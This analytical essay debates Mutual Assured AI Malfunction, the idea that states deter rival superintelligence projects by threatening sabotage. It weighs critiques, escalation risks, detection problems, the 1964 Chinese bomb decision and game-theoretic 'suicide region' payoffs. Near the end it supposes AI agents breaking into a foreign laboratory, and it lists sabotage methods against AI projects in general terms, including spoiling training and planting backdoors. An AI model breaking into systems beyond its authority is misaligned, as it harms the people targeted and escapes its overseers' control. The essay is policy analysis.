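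Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence because it could give the rival power over everyone else, or might endanger every country if the rival could not control it. They think no great power would wait to find out which would happen. They also consider AI projects easy to sabotage, because they depend on huge, visible data centres and on companies with weak security. In their view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, even if no government has adopted it as policy.

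### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues order the possible attacks from mildest to most severe. A state would start near the top of this table and move down only if milder measures failed.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
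| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power stations that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Striking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals probably wouldn't need missile strikes to stop a state's AI project. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so its developers might mistake covert sabotage for bad luck.

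Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. Inspections would help governments tell a data centre that runs chatbots from one that is training a dangerous model. AI inspectors might eventually examine a site and report only whether it had broken the rules, to protect its secrets.

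Under MAIM, states would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might not want companies to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, because a rival that cannot hack in may turn to missiles. But with weaker security, a spy able to damage a model could probably copy it too, and a trailing state might well prefer theft because it would gain the model instead of merely delaying its rival.

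### Why racing gives rivals a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and a limited attack might look safer to them than letting it succeed. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and would have to act before the project was finished.

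Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then it would be close and the United States could lose.

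This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to make it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent. It works even if he is wrong about the technology, because a rival's decision to attack depends on what its leaders believe. Racing takes less conviction than attacking, though. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of a decisive advantage might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on research, but it would hardly attack a nuclear power over the same chance. Two states might therefore race for years without either striking the other.

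Advocates of racing could also say that China does not yet take superintelligence seriously enough to attack, but if so, the United States has less need to hurry. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack, either to secure the benefits of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their conclusion as that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this creates a dilemma for advisers, because explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason for war.

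### Would a rival expect to lose its independence?

Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, though these are only one researcher's judgements.

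China's leaders have reasons to doubt the first claim. Their submarines and mobile missiles would be hard to destroy, and Chinese companies have usually matched American models within months. Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

Wildeford also criticises MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report that Wildeford and Delaney question whether the US or China could get far enough ahead, given how close the two are now. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does all the research, a small lead could become overwhelming very quickly. That would require the follower to speed up less than the leader, which is plausible if the follower is China, because it has fewer chips.

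An American promise not to abuse its superiority would do little to reassure China, because nobody could enforce the promise once the United States was supreme. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that the country would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to check that the final system had this limit.

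### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it notices the project early enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the online magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a new algorithm can matter as much and satellites cannot photograph it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and investors with R1, a model that cost far less to build than leading American models.

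Spies would also have to watch many companies at many sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories that develop advanced models. Chinese laboratories are harder for outsiders to infiltrate, although they publish more of their models. Each government has reason to understate its progress, and may not be able to tell whether a foreign spy wants to monitor a project or steal it.

The resulting mistakes could be dangerous in either direction. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service while the United States concludes that it is building superintelligence. Suppose a spy agency detects 90 percent of real attempts but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of years without one. If the chance of a real attempt in any year is 2 percent, only about 27 percent of the agency's alarms are real, so a leader who answered every alarm with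 missiles would usually hit a harmless project.

An escalation ladder makes such mistakes less harmful, because a leader can respond to an uncertain alarm with more spying or a minor cyberattack. But moving up the ladder takes time, and the policy analyst David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. They add that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but MAIM depends on leaders acting on that information.

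States may also struggle to tell when a rival's project has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully automated AI research, in which a large number of AIs design their own successors without people. Research is likely to reach that point gradually, and a foreign government could hardly measure how much of a company's research was led by its AI. Delaney notes that a state could add computing power in small steps, none large enough to provoke an attack.

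Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how severe the attack would have to be, yet the threat still seems to deter rivals. But an attack that takes down a power grid is easy to recognise, while a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not know it is approaching the point at which a rival would sabotage it.

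### Could sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently protect an above-ground AI data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground might take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Delaney notes that the United States could instead spread training across many sites, though this would also take time and money.

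Damaging a project is easier than ending it. Developers regularly save copies of a model while they train it, so a crash might set them back only hours or days. Bombing a data centre would not destroy a finished model if a copy existed elsewhere. Slight errors in the training data or the chips could do more lasting harm if nobody noticed them. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted a backdoor in an American model. If the claim were believable, the United States might not trust the model with its weapons, even if the backdoor did not exist.

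A trailing state would have to attack with weaker hacking tools than the leader's. As the leader's AI improved, it would get better at finding intruders, so cyber sabotage could become hardest when the trailing state most wanted it. Power lines, cooling equipment and human employees would still be vulnerable.

But sabotage might only need to delay the leader. A six-month delay, the least that Delaney counts as success, would cancel most of a seven-month lead. The leader could also use the same methods against its rival, probably with better tools, to extend its lead. Whether sabotage shortens or extends the lead therefore depends on which side can do more damage.

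### Would it accept the risk of war?

Governments already hack one another, and a covert cyberattack on an AI company might provoke little more than a protest. A missile strike would be far more dangerous, because China's intercontinental missiles are built to carry nuclear warheads, and one aimed at a data centre in Texas would look on American radar like the start of a nuclear attack. Delaney also considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electronics across the continent and set back AI by years. It might kill few people directly, but the United States would probably still treat it as a nuclear attack.

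Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because those attacks came after fighting had begun, they are better evidence that a state would strike data centres during a war, such as one over Taiwan, than that it would start a war by striking them.

In Fearon's auction of risk, China would be bidding to keep its independence, while the United States would be bidding only to get ahead. This supports Delaney's view that the United States could back down. But once missiles had hit American soil, the United States would also be defending itself, and its leaders might then accept as much risk as China's leaders would.

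### The decision not to attack China's bomb programme

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it expected China to test an atomic bomb. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and sabotage by secret agents or by commandos from Taiwan.

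In April 1964 a State Department paper advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It argued that a Chinese bomb would not be important enough to justify great political harm or military risk, and that destroying the known facilities would delay China by perhaps four or five years at best. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, but that they would reconsider if war with China broke out for some other reason.

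American intelligence had meanwhile misjudged the timing. In late August, analysts recognised that the test site at Lop Nur could be ready in about two months, but they thought China probably would not test a bomb until after the end of the year because it did not yet have enough nuclear material. They were expecting a plutonium bomb, but China had made one from enriched uranium, and it exploded on 16 October. The United States had satellite photographs of the right place and still misunderstood what China was doing. AI Frontiers expects much the same problem with chips and algorithms.

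The United States held back even though China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Anyone attacking American or Chinese data centres today would risk nuclear retaliation. But Johnson's advisers did not expect a few Chinese bombs to threaten the survival of the United States, which had thousands of its own. A leader who expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm his country would have much more reason to attack than Johnson had.

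Other preventive attacks have gone ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort against Iran. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these attacks on weaker enemies are little guide to whether China and the United States would bomb each other.

### Does the threat deter anyone?

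Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state gains little by giving in to the threat of sabotage, because abandoning its project would lose it about as much as the worst that sabotage alone could do. A project that costs $200 billion and has only a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage would still be worth attempting for a government that valued success at more than $2 trillion. Many governments would value world dominance far above that.

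The objection is strongest for cheap, covert sabotage. An attack that destroyed data centres would also deprive the victim of chips it could have used for other work. But threatening to do more damage than that brings back the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project, and it might avoid the most dangerous methods so as not to provoke an attack. If it refused inspections and fortified its data centres despite repeated warnings, other states would know what it intended. This is a more modest claim than saying that states would give up the attempt, although Hendrycks and Khoja believe that most would. They also reject the RAND criticism that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they see the pursuit of total dominance as the real aggression.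 A state that wanted superintelligence only for defence would disagree, but its rival might have no way to tell that its aims were defensive.

### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to show how two states might race to deploy AGI even though both expected to be worse off as a result. Either state can deploy first, at some loss to itself. If the AI is safe, the first state gets most or all of the prize, but if it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, whichever deployed it.

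Suppose the project costs 1 and the first state to deploy wins a prize worth 10 if the AI is safe. The AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1, or −13. The other can expect −20, because it shares the risk but has no chance of the prize. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here 1.25 to 26.25, the suicide region.

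Making the catastrophe worse does not remove the incentive to deploy first. If each state lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the first to deploy could expect a payoff of −193 and the other −200. Deploying first is still better by 7 because the larger loss falls on both states. The suicide region also widens, since the prize would have to exceed about 251 before deployment was worthwhile for its own sake.

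Fear of catastrophe can even encourage a state to hurry. If a government thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, the advantage of going first rises from 7 to 17 in the original example. Each government might believe its own AI is the safer one.

Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If it got half the prize, neither state would pay to go first, and the suicide region would disappear. With a prize of 10, the loser's share would have to reach about 44 percent to remove the temptation to go first, because the project costs so little compared with the prize. A state that came second but could still retaliate with nuclear weapons might keep its territory, its government and much of what it valued. Tan's assumption therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence can overcome a nuclear deterrent.

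Tan suggests a treaty that guarantees the loser a share. But a winner powerful enough to take everything could break the treaty, and a rival that expected this would have the same reason to rush as before.

The model also compares going first with letting the rival go first, so it leaves little room for mutual restraint. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all, and restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI catastrophe would exceed the winner's gain. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice similarly, as a trust dilemma in which each state would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In the example, each state could get 0 instead of −13 if it trusted the other to wait.

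In Tan's model, states cannot sabotage each other either. If a state could stop its rival for good with a payoff of −5, sabotage would be better than deploying first (−13) or waiting (−20). But an 8 percent risk of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe would lower the expected payoff to −13, the same as deploying first. MAIM is therefore most attractive when sabotage is reliable and unlikely to start a war. Neither a minor cyberattack nor a missile strike meets both conditions very well.

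Inspections could help a state trust its rival to wait, but Tan warns they might also reveal that the rival was about to finish. The trailing state could then rush out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, it might attack instead.

### Resilience and a channel to Beijing

Some of MAIM's critics want to make attacks less useful instead of threatening more of them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the American AI industry more resilient. A state that can recover quickly from sabotage has less reason to panic, much as a state with submarines at sea can wait before responding to a nuclear warning.

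Hendrycks and colleagues would keep data centres exposed so that no state could pursue dominance without risking sabotage. Stronger protections would shield a peaceful project and an aggressive one equally well. If a rival thought a project was aggressive, it would have an incentive to attack before the protections were ready.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

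An incident channel could help after an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, the United States could explain what had happened before China mistook it for sabotage. China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing.
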